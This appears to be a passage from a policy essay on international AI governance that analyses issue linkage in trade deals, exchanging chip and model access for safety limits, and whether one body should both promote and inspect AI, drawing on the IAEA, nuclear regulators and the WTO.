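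An extra issue can even block a package that would have passed. Suppose the exporter adds a third deal worth 6 to itself and −3 to the importer. The package is now worth 8 to the exporter and −1 to the importer, so the importer refuses, although the total gain has risen from 4 to 7. The negotiators must either drop the third deal or find a fourth that compensates the importer.

The order in which issues are negotiated also matters. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which countries that export polluting goods want to negotiate free trade before pollution. Once trade is free, they will produce more of these goods, so they bargain over pollution from a stronger position. A state that wants chips would likewise prefer to get them before discussing limits on their use.

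Linkage can also hurt states outside the bargain. In a model by Nuno Limão, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The offer is worth more if other countries pay a high tariff, so the large country has a reason to raise its tariffs on outsiders. A chip exporter that offered access to its chips in return for safety rules would have the same reason to tighten its export controls on non-members.

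### Cheating on linked agreements

Even a balanced package can collapse later if a state gains by cheating. No world government can force states to keep their promises, so an agreement lasts only while states do better by keeping it than by breaking it. In the simplest model, a state that cheats gains once, and its partner then stops cooperating for good. Cooperation lasts if the future benefits the cheater would lose are worth more than that one gain.

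Governments usually value later benefits less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 0.8 times as much as the same benefit today, a benefit in two years for 0.64 times as much, and so on. A benefit received every year from next year on therefore counts for 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 times the yearly benefit. In this example, issue A is worth 3 a year to each state, and a state gains 8 by cheating on it. Issue B is worth 2 a year, and a state gains 10 by cheating on it.

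| Agreement | Future loss | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 | Holds |
| B alone | 4 × 2 = 8 | 10 | Fails |
| A and B linked | 20 | 18 | Both hold |
| A and B linked, B more tempting | 20 | 22 | Both fail |

When the two issues are linked, cheating on either ends cooperation on both. A state that cheats may as well cheat on both at once, so the table adds up the gains as well as the losses. The loss from cheating on issue A exceeds the gain by 4, which is enough to offset issue B, where the gain exceeds the loss by 2. Cooperation therefore holds on both. In the last row, the gain from cheating on B rises to 14, which is 6 more than the loss. A's margin of 4 can't offset that, so cooperation fails on both issues, although it would have held on A without the link.

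*Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (McGinnis, 1986) shows formally that linking repeated games can make cooperation rational in a game where it would otherwise fail. *Linkage Politics* (1997) extends the idea to a government's bargains at home and abroad, where a surplus of credibility in one can make up for a deficit in the other. It also gives conditions under which governments do better not to link the two.

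Linking two identical issues does not help in this model. Cooperation on two copies of A would have held without the link (24 against 16), and cooperation on two copies of B still fails with it (16 against 20). Conconi traces this result to Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, who studied firms that collude in several markets. A central body therefore gains enforcement power from covering more issues only if states have a lot to lose and little reason to cheat on some of them.

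Using A's spare 4 to support B may also mean that states can't use it to make the rules on A stricter. The table doesn't show this because it treats cooperation as all or nothing, while real agreements can be stricter or looser. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes a "grand international agreement" as a way to reallocate slack enforcement power when the issues are separable. If the issues interact, linking them can create or destroy enforcement power, but economists' models differ on which interactions help. The paper finds that linkage works better when issues are substitutes and can backfire when they are complements. Conconi reports that in Limão's work on trade and pollution, by contrast, linkage can improve cooperation on both issues when they are complements.

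The model also assumes that everyone can see who has cheated. Suppose instead that each of two agreements has a 5% chance a year of collapsing over a false accusation. If the states link them, each has a nearly 10% chance of collapsing, because a mistake about either ends both. This would matter for AI, since a hidden training run is hard to detect and a data centre doing permitted work could appear to be hosting one.

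### Penalties for staying out

States are tempted to stay out of agreements on problems such as climate change, because they benefit from other states' efforts anyway. Cooperation on trade is easier, because any two countries can reward or punish each other directly. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines what happens when members of an agreement put tariffs on countries that stay out. It opens with Emmanuel Macron, who told the UN in 2018 that there should be no new trade agreements with powers that do not respect the Paris climate agreement. His suggestion at Bridgetown that market access should depend on AI principles similarly links trade to another issue.

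The economist William Nordhaus had proposed a "climate club" of this kind, but assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate against its tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find this promise credible. If outsiders can retaliate, a country that joins the club avoids a tariff war with its members but enters one with everyone else.

Suppose each of eleven countries gains 3 by staying out of the club and loses 1 from every tariff war it is in. If six others have joined, an outsider that joins avoids tariff wars with those six but starts them with the four still outside. Its net trade gain of 2 is less than the 3 it gives up. If seven others have joined, it avoids seven wars and starts three, so it is better off joining. Once membership passes this tipping point, every country wants to be a member. If membership stays below it, the club collapses and may have damaged trade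 in the meantime.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested two rules for deciding on the link in a laboratory game. Under the first, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group. Under the second, linkage took effect only if the number of votes reached the tipping point. Groups attempted linkage more often under the first rule but coordinated successfully more often under the second. Overall they did better under the second, especially when cooperation on trade was worth little compared with the public good. Players in a laboratory have far less at stake than governments do, but the second rule resembles the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in certain ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders and required a minimum number of members before it took effect.

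### Evidence from farm talks and alliances

It is hard to test whether linkage works, because states choose when to use it and leave few records of failed offers. Two political scientists have made the most direct attempts.

Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied American efforts to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. She chose farming because governments protect it stubbornly. Each of her 267 cases, 153 with Japan and 114 with the EU, is one product in one negotiation, such as beef in one round of talks. She graded the link between farming and other sectors from 0, for talks about farming alone, to 3, for talks in which governments had to accept or reject everything together. She estimated how this link affected the chance of major liberalisation, controlling for other factors, including American threats and economic growth.

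Moving from no link to the strongest one raised that chance by about 70 percentage points in Japan, give or take 11, and by 41 points in the EU. Moving from no threat to the most severe one raised it by 38 points in Japan but had no clear effect in the EU. A ruling that the policy broke trade law raised it by 66 points in Japan but made no significant difference in the EU. Of the three, only a wide agenda clearly worked on both governments, though the other two can also move a reluctant government, as they did in Japan.

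Davis explains the effect through domestic politics. Farmers lobby hard against imports, while manufacturers usually ignore talks about beef or rice. But if manufacturers can get an export deal only if there is also a farm deal, they start lobbying for both. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), she traced this process in case studies. However, her scale grades the setting of the talks and doesn't record who offered what. Much of the evidence at its top grade also comes from a single negotiation, the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, so anything else that was special about those years could account for part of the result.

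*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compares negotiations over military alliances in which a state offered trade concessions with similar negotiations in which no state did. Poast used diplomatic histories to find negotiations that had failed and combined them with a database of those that had succeeded. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. However, historians may have left out some offers made in failed talks, and when Poast allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points.

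His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, tested whether trade provisions also help alliances last. It looked at buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and whose allies are tempted to abandon them. Buffer states with trade provisions in their alliances suffered fewer invasions and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than those without.

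Only 12 of the 308 negotiations that involved at least one European power between 1815 and 1945 included an offer on trade. Before 1860, such offers seem to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, although the number of cases is very small. Poast thinks this was because European governments did not yet value free trade much and suspected Britain's motives for promoting it. If he is right, a wide agenda helps only when the added issues include something the reluctant state wants.

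### How the trade agenda grew and stalled

The first GATT talks, which took eight months in 1947, dealt with tariffs, but later rounds covered more subjects. The Tokyo Round ended in 1979 with ten agreements, and governments could choose which to sign. Farm exporters gained little from the round. According to Davis, the United States claimed that it could not accept a deal without farm reform, but it refused to negotiate over its own farm protection.

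In the Uruguay Round, governments added services, investment and intellectual property to the agenda and treated the negotiations as a "single undertaking". This meant that no part was final until every part was agreed, and that each member then had to accept nearly all the agreements together.

The package let governments trade stronger intellectual property rules for market access. They had negotiated patents and copyright mainly at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency whose treaties had weak enforcement. Rich countries owned most of the world's patents and wanted stronger rules, but at WIPO they had little to offer in return. In trade talks they could offer access to their markets for farm goods and textiles. They also gained a means of enforcement, because a country that breaks the WTO's patent rules may face tariffs on unrelated exports. Developing countries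 had to extend patents to medicines, while some of the textile quotas they wanted removed lasted until 2005.

The link produced no farm deal for the first four years. In December 1990, Latin American negotiators walked out of a meeting in Brussels and refused to discuss anything else until the United States, Europe and Japan agreed to substantial farm reform. A year later Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, combined all the subjects in one draft on his own initiative. Japan's exporters endorsed it at once and pressed their government to give way on farming. In 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports, and the EU agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20%. By contrast, when Asian and Pacific countries held voluntary talks on several sectors in 1998, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses kept quiet.

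Countries had less choice about accepting the Uruguay Round package than the idea of an exchange suggests. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT when they joined the WTO, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The result came partly from each of the two methods that Tollison and Willett distinguished.

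WTO members took the same approach in the Doha Round, which they launched in 2001 and planned to finish by the start of 2005. The talks broke down in July 2008, largely because the United States, India and China could not agree on how far developing countries might raise farm tariffs when imports surged. Governments had by then made progress on many other subjects, but under the single undertaking they could not put most of it into effect. As of 2026, the round still has no overall agreement.

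The Uruguay and Doha Rounds both used a single undertaking, so the rule cannot by itself explain why the first succeeded and the second failed. Rich countries had less to offer in the Doha Round because they had already cut most of their industrial tariffs. They could also no longer leave for a new organisation and expect everyone to follow. India, Brazil and China had become more important markets and were more willing to refuse. Because the agenda was wide, such a refusal blocked agreement on more issues, and everybody else lost more.

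Members have since turned to single subjects. In 2013 they agreed to simplify customs procedures, which nearly all of them favoured, but India blocked the agreement's formal adoption for several months in 2014 to get better terms for its public food stocks. A narrow agenda doesn't guarantee speed either. Members had been discussing fishing subsidies since 2001 when they agreed in 2022 to ban some harmful ones. That agreement entered into force in September 2025, and it left the subsidies that encourage overfishing by large fleets for later talks.

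Groups of WTO members have also negotiated without the rest. More than 120 of them support an agreement to make foreign investment easier, but India and a few others were able to keep it out of the WTO's rules at the 2024 ministerial meeting because the WTO decides by consensus. Many states have also signed regional trade agreements outside the WTO, of which 287 were in force in May 2018. According to Conconi, wide agendas are more common in regional talks because bargaining is easier with fewer parties. But a long list of subjects may contain little of substance. She cites a study of 14 EU and 14 American trade agreements, which found that the EU's had almost four times as many provisions on subjects beyond the WTO's mandate, but that many of these were legally unenforceable.

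### Safety limits in exchange for chips and models

The most promising exchange among AI issues is the one in the first table. Countries with little computing power want chips, models and training, and supplier countries want assurance that nobody will use these to build something dangerous. Guterres's proposals at Bridgetown include both independent evaluation and support for every country, although he did not make one a condition of the other. EU trade policy offers a precedent. The EU lowers tariffs for vulnerable developing countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring, and it can withdraw tariff cuts from developing countries that violate certain standards.

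The form of access affects whether the exchange will last, because a benefit deters cheating only if the cheater would lose it. A supplier can cut off a model within minutes if customers use it over the internet. Chips are harder to take back, but an exporter can deliver them in batches and withhold the next one. If it delivers a whole data centre at the start, the importer has less to lose by cheating and more computing power to cheat with. Open models are the weakest inducement because no one can recall them.

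Access might also change domestic politics in the way Davis describes. Chip makers and cloud companies have little reason to lobby for international inspection, but they would have one if it opened foreign markets to them. Such an exchange does not always win over opponents, though. In the United States, the Clinton administration added side agreements on labour and the environment to win support for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which passed against strong opposition. In *Electoral logics of trade coalitions*, Lee treats the agreement as an example of both the potential and the limits of linkage.

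The same exchange is much harder between the United States and China. Both train advanced models, so a deal would have to limit both. In October 2026, after the leaders of several American AI companies called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They proposed that the United States seek limits on both countries and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses. Offering equal limits makes this more than simple coercion, but Barrett and Dannenberg's doubt about tariffs still applies. China can retaliate, for instance by restricting exports of the rare earths that electronics makers need, and a failed threat could leave the two countries with less trade and no limits.

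Other issues would be more useful to block than to offer as concessions. Nearly every government would benefit from rapid warnings about dangerous AI incidents, common testing methods, and safeguards against biological misuse. These could pass on their own, so including them in a package would only let states delay them over another issue, such as autonomous weapons, much as India delayed the customs agreement over its food stocks.

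Linking warnings about incidents to limits on frontier training would also carry the risk in the last row of the enforcement table. A state might gain a great deal by secretly training a far more capable model than its rivals, and if the limits collapsed, the warnings would stop when states most needed them. It would be safer to agree on warnings and testing separately and early, and to confine the package to training limits and access to chips and models. If negotiators started work on a single package covering everything in December 2026 and took 91 months, as the Uruguay Round did, they would finish in July 2034.

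## Which jobs to combine in one body

If states accept limits on training in exchange for access to chips and models, a single body could both supply the access and inspect the data centres. It could then cut off a state that cheated without waiting for another institution to act. But its staff would have to win countries over as customers while checking whether they break the rules. This conflict is between the body's functions, so even a body that dealt only with AI chips could have it.

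### Why staff neglect what nobody can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic theory of such conflicts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

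In the model, staff choose how much effort t to put into each task. The employer sees only imperfect measures μ(t) of that effort and pays α for each point on them. Staff choose t to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t), which is their expected pay minus the personal cost of the work. Knowing this, the employer chooses α to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here B is the benefit of the work, Σ describes the errors in the measures, and r is how much staff dislike risk. The last term is the cost of making people's income depend on luck. If the errors in measuring one task are very large, rewarding that task directly costs too much. But when tasks compete for the same hours, a reward for any other task draws effort away from the poorly measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should then weaken the other rewards, and may do best to pay a fixed salary. An employer who can divide the work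 should make one person responsible for each task, and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI body has 20 staff. Each does one unit of work a month if success brings a reward, and 0.8 units on a flat salary. A unit of work on access, such as connecting a ministry to a good model, is worth 2. A unit of inspection is worth 4, but after 8 units a month there is nothing dangerous left to find. Access work can be measured by counting the ministries connected, but inspection is hard to measure because nobody can count the disasters it prevented, and a careless report that finds nothing wrong looks the same as a careful one.

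| Design | Units of access | Units of inspection | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office, rewards for access | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| One office, flat pay | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Two offices, rewards for access only | 10 | 8 | 52 |
| One office, flat pay, useful shared knowledge | 8 | 8 | 56 |

If promotion depends on results that managers can count, everyone works on access, including any staff employed as inspectors. Flat pay removes the incentive to favor access, so staff divide their time as instructed, but they do less work. Two offices of ten people do better, because the body can reward the access office without drawing anyone away from inspection.

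The last row includes a benefit of keeping the staff together. People who arrange access know which ministries have bought large numbers of chips and why. If this knowledge raises the value of each unit of inspection from 4 to 5, and splitting the staff between two offices would lose it, a single office does better.

International officials rarely earn bonuses, so their careers matter more to them than their current pay. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) applies the multitask problem to government officials who work to build a reputation. It finds that pursuing several missions weakens their incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. It predicts that agencies with many missions will get less autonomy and that officials will work harder if they specialise. A combined body may therefore work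 less, whereas the risk in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is that it works hard at the wrong thing.

### Two American agencies that Congress and a minister broke up

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic case of an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. A 1954 law made it responsible for encouraging private nuclear power, licensing the plants and keeping them safe. Its success in promotion was visible in the reactors that utilities ordered, but its success in safety was harder to see because accidents were rare anyway. In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but promoters and regulators still answered to the same commissioners. Hearings on emergency cooling systems, which began in 1972, revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the safety rules it was defending.

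Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and development. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, which had inherited much of the AEC's staff.

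Congress has since complained of the opposite fault, and in 2024 it ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The complaint fits the multitask theory. The public blames a pure safety regulator for accidents but hardly notices when useful plants go unbuilt, so the regulator can neglect benefits for much the same reason that the AEC neglected danger. An AI inspectorate with no other job would have a similar incentive to refuse whatever it was unsure about.

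The second break-up followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, which killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department. Since 1982 it had overseen the safety of offshore drilling, promoted offshore development and collected the government's revenue from it. The department began to dissolve MMS about a month after the spill started (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). The Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, said MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate revenue office opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for safety and for energy development followed a year later.

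Salazar made this diagnosis while oil was still flowing from the well. Carrigan, a political scientist who studied MMS in depth, found it too simple. The agency's revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and its offshore staff mainly in Louisiana, so the revenue staff had little chance to distract the inspectors. Politicians and much of the public also wanted more drilling, and a separate safety bureau would have felt that pressure too. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he spoke of the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster.

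### Regulators with one purpose and with several

Two break-ups can't show whether combined agencies generally do worse, because the ones that work well don't attract hearings. Carrigan therefore compared a broad set of US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores for their programmes. Regulators that also had other functions met their goals less well than the rest. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) likewise found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. Confusion seems to be part of the reason. Employees of these agencies were less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals, according to a review of Carrigan's book by the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

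These results fit Dewatripont and colleagues' theory better than Holmstrom and Milgrom's. An agency that focuses on measurable results should do well on at least some of its official goals, yet the combined regulators did worse on those goals overall. They may also have neglected unmeasured work, but the scores did not cover it. The comparison does not establish whether splitting these agencies would have helped, because governments may give mixed jobs to agencies whose subjects are already difficult.

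Carrigan himself concludes that one agency can sometimes do better than two, even when its goals conflict, because the work towards them may need close coordination. He describes the debate after the 2008 financial crisis over whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should keep supervising banks. Critics argued that it might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Ben Bernanke, its chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, stressed its expertise, and defenders of the existing structure added that supervising banks gave it data for monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which is housed in the Federal Reserve and has its own head.

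Internal walls between the jobs are a possible compromise, but Carrigan notes that they can also block the exchange of knowledge that justified combining them. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research and found that formal structure does not fully determine performance. The distance between offices, the mix of professions among the staff and common procedures can reinforce or undo the formal design. For example, the NRC's staff brought old habits into the new agency after 1975.

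### How nuclear inspection came with nuclear aid

All these agencies belonged to a government that could order firms to accept inspection. An international body usually needs each state's consent. This is a reason to combine functions, because a state may accept one it dislikes in order to get one it wants.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has both promoted and inspected nuclear technology since 1957. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. Under Article II of its Statute, it must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace ..." and ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance is not used to further any military purpose. Article III lists its functions, including supplying materials, training scientists, setting safety standards and running inspections, known as safeguards. Article XII ties the aid to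 the inspections. Inspectors get access to the projects that the agency assists, and if a state breaks the terms and fails to correct this, the agency's Board can suspend assistance and demand the return of materials. The Board also reports the violation to the UN Security Council.

A country that wanted a reactor through the agency therefore had to accept inspectors with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed to inspection of all their nuclear material, and the treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Inspections have since become intrusive, but the agency now has 178 member states by his count, equal to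 92% of the UN's membership.

It is hard to say how much of this the aid achieved. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. The superpowers had rejected more ambitious ideas when they lacked this common interest. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Aid probably made inspection easier for smaller states to accept, but the superpowers also pressed them to accept it.

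The main criticism of the combination is that aid spreads the means to build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. That was a deal between governments, not an IAEA project, so it is evidence against nuclear promotion in general more than against the agency. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the IAEA's own technical assistance and found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. States already interested in weapons may have been more likely to ask for such help, which would explain some of the link.

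Inspectors also missed secret nuclear programmes. Iraq's was uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran's came to light in 2002, which led to sanctions and then to the nuclear deal of 2015 (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). In Iraq, inspectors checked the sites the government declared and had little authority to look elsewhere, so weak legal powers explain this failure better than a wish to please customers does. The agency responded with a stronger agreement on access, which states can choose to accept.

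Two features of the IAEA may have kept the multitask problem small. Its inspectors and aid staff work in separate departments, each with its own head. The inspectors also check something measurable, which is whether a plant's stocks of nuclear material match its records. The agency plans its inspections around the amounts that could make a bomb, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

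### The proposal for an IAEA for AI

Guterres, several companies and the Pope were among those who raised the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, worked it out in detail the following year. His International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and states followed them, and promote research and access. It would have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, encouraging frontier AI as well as making it safe. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats nuclear institutions as a template, because they spread peaceful nuclear energy while restricting weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

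Belfield would build the agency up gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share the results, and their common methods would become international standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, try out remote monitoring of chips, and eventually send auditors to data centres. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to any state without a certified system of regulation. Access to chips would give states a reason to comply, as access to reactors once did. Chips should be easier to withhold than reactors were, since Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

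Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor a model's training, though he accepts critics' objection that they cannot weigh the finished software as they can uranium. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A training run 10,000 times as large, which he considers possible by 2030, would be hard to hide because it would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He acknowledges that his case weakens if algorithms improve significantly or if developers learn to spread training over many sites, since they could then build powerful models in places that are harder to find.

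Inspectors would also learn less about the danger from counting chips than from counting plutonium. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium is roughly one bomb, but inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what a model can do. Finding that out takes skilled testing, and testers who find no dangerous capability may have missed one. An AI agency would therefore face the multitask problem more severely than the IAEA does, and could face it even within its inspection department. If managers judged inspectors by the number of chips they counted, the inspectors would count diligently and put less work into testing models.

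Researchers also disagree about whether inspection could work at all. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more doubtful, arguing that verifying limits on advanced AI raises problems that may have no technical solution, and that major powers have never clearly restricted a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty.

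Another objection is that states agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield sees considerable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. But evidence may not be enough, because a government that agrees a model is dangerous may want it for that reason. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power but do not see this as a reason to limit it by treaty.

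Hatz thinks critics who reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often expect the two to be too similar. Learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also useful, and past proposals such as the Baruch Plan show that governments have seriously discussed very ambitious controls. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that an AI agency should copy the IAEA's mandate.

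An AI agency would also have to deal with companies, which own most of the important models. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, reported in March 2026 on how AI might make harmful chemicals easier to design, but it can't compel an AI company to hand over its safety tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*. National regulators can compel companies to do this. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which national regulators would inspect the companies, and an international organisation would judge the regulators and certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation. The international staff would have less direct contact with the companies, but a government eager for investment might appoint a lenient regulator, which would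 move the multitask problem to the national level.

The case for putting access and inspection in one agency is strongest if the agency can withdraw access, for example by holding back the next batch of chips. The inspectors would still need their own head, budget and career ladder, and the access office should have no say in their promotions. They should be able to stop a delivery of chips and report directly to member states. The two offices could still share records of who has received what, which was the reason for combining them in the example. A body that only trains officials and hands out open models has nothing to withhold from a cheater, so adding inspection would create a conflict of interest without giving the body bargaining power.

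### Why the UN separated its scientists from its diplomats

Writers on AI governance were grouping possible functions before any of the present bodies existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four models: a body that builds expert consensus, one that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, one that gives countries access to advanced AI, and one that carries out safety research. The same year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature and found seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, policy coordination, rule enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected several institutions to emerge within and across such areas, rather than a single solution.

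These groupings are useful for checking what a mandate leaves out. They are less useful for deciding which functions to combine, because one body can perform several of them, as the IAEA does. The UN chose to give scientific assessment and political discussion to separate institutions.

The earlier plan by Canada and France was less strict about this. The French government's draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* would have made the panel both a global point of reference for research results and a convener of international initiatives. Participants would have used the panel to support and guide the adoption of AI based on human rights, inclusion and diversity. A government that disliked this agenda would have had reason to distrust the research.

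ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows that the Global Digital Compact listed scientific understanding, compatible rules and help for developing countries under one objective. But the Compact kept the scientific Panel and the Dialogue separate. The UN's advisory body on AI had recommended this separation shortly before, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent for the Panel.

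Two UN organisations set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. After the IPCC's first report in 1990, the General Assembly gave the task of negotiating a climate treaty to a separate committee, which finished the treaty in 1992. The multitask problem helps to explain why separating the two jobs makes sense. Outsiders can see a signed agreement more easily than they can judge the quality of a scientific assessment, so the leaders of a body that did both would be tempted to soften findings that stood in the way of a deal. Separation also lets researchers go on publishing when diplomats are deadlocked.

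Governments have some political influence over the IPCC because they approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This slows the work and can weaken the wording, but it also makes the result harder for governments to dismiss. The AI Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation, so governments mainly influence the Panel by choosing its members. The Panel also reports every year, while the IPCC takes several years over each full assessment, and line-by-line approval would be hard to fit into an annual schedule.

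In exchange for this independence, the Panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. That rule helps to explain why the Panel recommended no reforms to redistribute computing power. The experts who know the problem best can't propose a remedy, and the diplomats in the Dialogue don't have to adopt one. The Montreal Protocol keeps its expert panels separate from the negotiators but lets the parties ask them which substitutes for a chemical are available and what these would cost. States could similarly let the Dialogue ask the AI Panel about, for example, the likely effects of three different compute thresholds, and still make the choice themselves.

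### What WAICO's founding agreement combines

WAICO's agreement puts far more functions in one organisation. According to Magliveras's summary, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and fair environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 lists six functions. Magliveras remarks that these arguably overlap with the purposes, and several do read like aims. "Promote global AI governance", for instance, gives officials little idea of what work to do.

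The table matches each function to the purpose it seems to serve best and adds a result that staff could report. The matches and results are interpretations, since the agreement does not connect its list of functions to its list of purposes.

| Function in Article 3 | Main purpose served | Result that staff could count |
|---|---|---|
| A platform to match supply and demand among members | Access | Deals arranged |
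| Cooperation on building skills and capacity | Access | People trained |
| Aligning strategies, rules and technical standards | Cooperation, risk | Standards agreed |
| Joint research and an open-source ecosystem | Access, cooperation | Projects and models released |
| Promoting global governance and convergence with the UN process | Risk, cooperation | Meetings and statements |
| Working with other international organisations | Cooperation | Agreements signed |

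Risk is one of the four purposes, but no function is devoted to it. Article 3 does not mention testing models, investigating incidents or inspecting anything. Members could deal with risk through the function on common standards, and a good standard for testing would be valuable. But staff could also fulfil that function with standards that help members' products work together, which companies would welcome and members would find easier to agree on. If Dewatripont and colleagues are right, such a broad and fuzzy set of missions should also weaken officials' incentives.

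WAICO's finances are likely to push it further towards access. Article 9 lets it accept money from companies and individuals as well as governments, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. These rules should stop an obvious attempt to buy a decision, but they offer less protection against ordinary budget pressure. WAICO can bring in money by arranging deals and training people, whereas it would probably lose some by warning about a member's most popular model.

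WAICO has no inspectors, so the conflict between promoting and regulating a technology that troubled the AEC hardly arises yet. The bigger weakness for now is that WAICO plans to spread AI without asking for inspection in return, giving up the exchange that helped the IAEA. Members used to unconditional help would probably see a later demand for inspection as a loss.

The agreement allows a better division of work. It creates only a Council and a Secretariat, but the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. It could create a subsidiary body for risk, fund it only from members' regular contributions, and let it publish its findings without permission from the staff who arrange the deals.

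## How the body decides

A body's decision rule affects how much it gets done and how often members must accept decisions they voted against. WAICO's Council can decide by two-thirds of those voting when consensus fails, so it could create a separate body for risk even if some members objected. A UN committee needs only a simple majority, while MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each.

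### Two costs of a voting rule

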